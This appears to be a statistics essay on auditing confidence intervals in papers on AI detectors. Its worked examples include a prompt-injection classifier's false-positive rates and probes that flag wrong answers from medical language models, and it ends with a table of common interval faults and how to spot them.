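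When two detectors are compared on the same examples, the standard errors also show how much the pairing helped. *PaperCritic* reports F1 scores of 45.1% (39.2% to 50.8%) for its own model and 39.3% (33.6% to 44.8%) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paired interval for the 5.8-point gap is −0.8 to 12.6. These intervals imply standard errors of 2.96 and 2.87 points for the two scores and 3.41 points for the gap, which correspond to a correlation of about 0.3 between the scores. If the analysis had ignored the pairing, the standard error of the gap would have been about 4.13 points.

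The reader can next check that the rates are possible. A rate from one run on $n$ examples is a whole number divided by $n$. With 500 negatives, one false alarm gives an FPR of 0.2%, so a "TPR at 0.1% FPR" must come from a threshold with no false alarms or from interpolation.

The same arithmetic can show whether a number comes from one run or several, because the mean of five runs is a whole number divided by $5n$. It also applies to the ends of a percentile interval, since each end is the rate in some resample. (Software that interpolates between neighbouring resamples can break this rule, but rarely does, because many resamples share the same rate.)

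The last check is to compare the two arms of the interval, which are the distances from the estimate to each end. For a metric close to 1, the lower arm should be longer, because there is more room below the estimate than above it. For an FPR close to 0, the upper arm should be longer. The check works best when the estimate is near 0 or 1. In the running example, the arms should differ by only about 0.003, so equal arms would not be suspicious.

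Even when an interval correctly extends further on one side of the estimate than the other, the longer side can still be too short. In Anglin's simulations, when a percentile interval missed a high true rate, it was usually because the lower end was too high.

### An average of five runs with two kinds of interval

Shire and Kim trained each of their neural detectors from five seeds and report the mean of the five results. They also give a bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples of the test examples, but they don't say whether they resampled the predictions of one run or of all five. The published numbers suggest that they used one run for some metrics and all five for others.

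One of their test sets contains 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics, taken from public sources. The detector built on DeBERTa-v3 flagged 31.44% of them, with an interval of 28.81% to 34.24%. A single run can't produce the lower endpoint, because 251 flags in 872 is 28.78% and 252 is 28.90%. A mean of five runs can, because 1,256 flags in 4,360 is 28.81%. Of the 12 endpoints for two detectors on three sets of such prompts, 11 are impossible for a single run, and all 12 are possible for a mean of five.

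The interval's width is also consistent with an average over runs. It corresponds to a standard error of 1.39 points, compared with 1.57 for a single run, and averaging over runs that disagree about some prompts reduces the variation in this way. The outside detectors were run only once, and their intervals have the width expected of a single run. So on these prompts, the estimate and the interval seem to describe the same statistic.

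They probably don't on the main test set, which has 2,070 injections and 1,848 harmless prompts. All six intervals there extend further towards the limit than away from it. DistilBERT's FPR is 2.45%, with an interval of 1.52% to 2.87%, which extends more than twice as far towards zero as away from it. A single run can't produce an FPR of exactly 2.45%, but it can produce either endpoint, with 28 or 53 flags. The DeBERTa detector's endpoints are also possible, with 13 and 30 flags. The probability that all four endpoints would fit by coincidence is about 0.1%.

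These intervals most likely come from one set of predictions, such as a single run or a majority vote, that was slightly better than the average run. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the paper neither confirms nor rules it out. The effect is small. A Wilson interval around 2.45% would run from 1.8% to 3.3%, so the published upper end is slightly too low.

The authors describe the bootstrap intervals as narrow and in agreement with the standard deviations over seeds. For the 872 prompts, however, the standard deviation over seeds is 5.25 points, almost four times the bootstrap standard error. These two measures need not agree. Combining them for the mean of five runs gives an interval of roughly 26% to 37%. That is still far above the authors' target of 10%, so their main conclusion, that the detector flags too many harmless prompts about security, holds.

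Shire and Kim handle the same distinction well when they test a remedy. Adding harmless prompts with injection-like wording to DistilBERT's training data lowered its FPR on the 872 prompts from 46.1% to 39.0%. The bootstrap interval for the change excluded zero, but a paired *t*-test over the five seeds gave a p-value of 0.13. Because the remedy changes the training, they give more weight to the *t*-test and call the improvement suggestive.

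They omit intervals for AUROC because they consider the bootstrap unreliable for values as close to 1 as those of the two neural detectors (0.9983 and 0.9974). They report the standard deviation over seeds instead. For the AUROC of 0.9983, this is 0.0004, smaller than the Hanley–McNeil standard error of about 0.0006. An interval on the logit scale would run from roughly 0.996 to 0.999. The detector misorders about 6,500 of the 3.8 million pairs, so the interval does not have zero width, as it would if separation were perfect.

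Another set contains 600 harmless prompts that the authors wrote, in eight families of 75. Their bootstrap resampled individual prompts. If the interval had to cover results on new families, an intra-class correlation of 0.1 would make it about three times as wide.

### Narrow intervals as evidence of stability

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to detect when four language models answer medical questions wrongly. They report AUROCs between 0.767 and 0.863 from five-fold cross-validation. They computed bootstrap intervals to confirm that these scores did not depend on one favourable split of the data, and took the narrow intervals as a sign of stability. They don't state the number of resamples, the seed or the unit they resampled.

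For the model BioMistral, the AUROC is 0.808 and the interval runs from 0.803 to 0.814, which implies a standard error of 0.0030. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.0031 for 9,374 wrong answers and 11,634 right ones, so the size of the test set explains why the interval is narrow. Any probe with the same AUROC on 21,000 independent examples, even a fragile one, would have an interval of similar width.

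The interval does show that sampling error is small for further questions from the same four datasets in the same proportions. It gives little information about how much the result depends on the split. The authors shuffled the data into folds with one fixed seed, and the close match in width suggests that they resampled the finished scores without retraining. Repeating the cross-validation with several new shuffles would test the effect of the split directly. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of each model's best layer by its AUROC, but with a standard error of 0.003, that choice probably raises the reported AUROC by only a few thousandths.

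A larger problem comes from pooling the datasets, because the share of wrong answers differs greatly between them. BioMistral answered 61% and 57% of the questions wrongly in two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA. In two sets of questions about biomedical research, the shares were 29% and 4.5%. A "detector" that ignores the answer and outputs the error rate of the dataset would already have a pooled AUROC of 0.719. The published counts allow the same calculation for all four models:

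| Language model | Reported AUROC | AUROC from knowing only the dataset | AUROC within MedMCQA | AUROC within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.667 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

The last two columns show results for probes that Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested on one dataset. For Llama, the probe clearly detects something about the answers. For PMC-LLaMA, most of the pooled AUROC could come from distinguishing exam questions from research questions, although the table can't prove this. Resampling the pooled examples keeps the mix of datasets nearly constant, so the interval stays narrow in either case.

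The results on unfamiliar questions are consistent with this. When a probe for PMC-LLaMA was trained on one set of exam questions and tested on the other, the AUROC was 0.492 in one direction and 0.466 in the other, no better than guessing. For Llama, it was 0.762 and 0.821. A reader who took the narrow intervals to mean stable performance on new medical questions would be badly wrong about PMC-LLaMA and roughly right about Llama.

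### Faults and their signs

The widths in this table are for the running example, where the AUROC interval should be about 0.050 wide. Several faults can produce similar numbers, so each sign is a reason to check the methods or ask the authors.

| Fault | Sign in the published numbers |
|---|---|
| The authors divided the resamples' standard deviation by $\sqrt{B}$ | The AUROC interval is about 0.0005 wide with 10,000 resamples |
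| They treated positive–negative pairs as independent | The AUROC interval is about 0.002 wide |
| They printed one standard error either side as a 95% interval | The interval is half the expected width |
| They ignored clusters | The width matches independent examples, although many examples share a template, person or source |
| They kept the threshold fixed in an interval for TPR at 1% FPR | The interval is about 14 points wide instead of 23 |
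| They used too few negatives for the stated FPR | The FPR times the number of negatives is below 1, or below 10 for a bootstrap interval |
| They interpolated between thresholds | The TPR of a single run, times the number of positives, is not close to a whole number |
| The estimate and the interval describe different statistics | The longer arm points towards 0 or 1, or the endpoints are possible for one run and the estimate is not |
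| They used a symmetric formula too close to a limit | The arms are equal although the metric is near 0 or 1, or an endpoint lies outside that range |
| They bootstrapped a perfect result | The interval runs from 1 to 1, or from 0 to 0 |
| They compared two detectors as if each had its own test set | The squared standard error of the difference equals the sum of the other two squared |
| They pooled datasets with different shares of positives | The pooled AUROC is well above the AUROC within most of the datasets |
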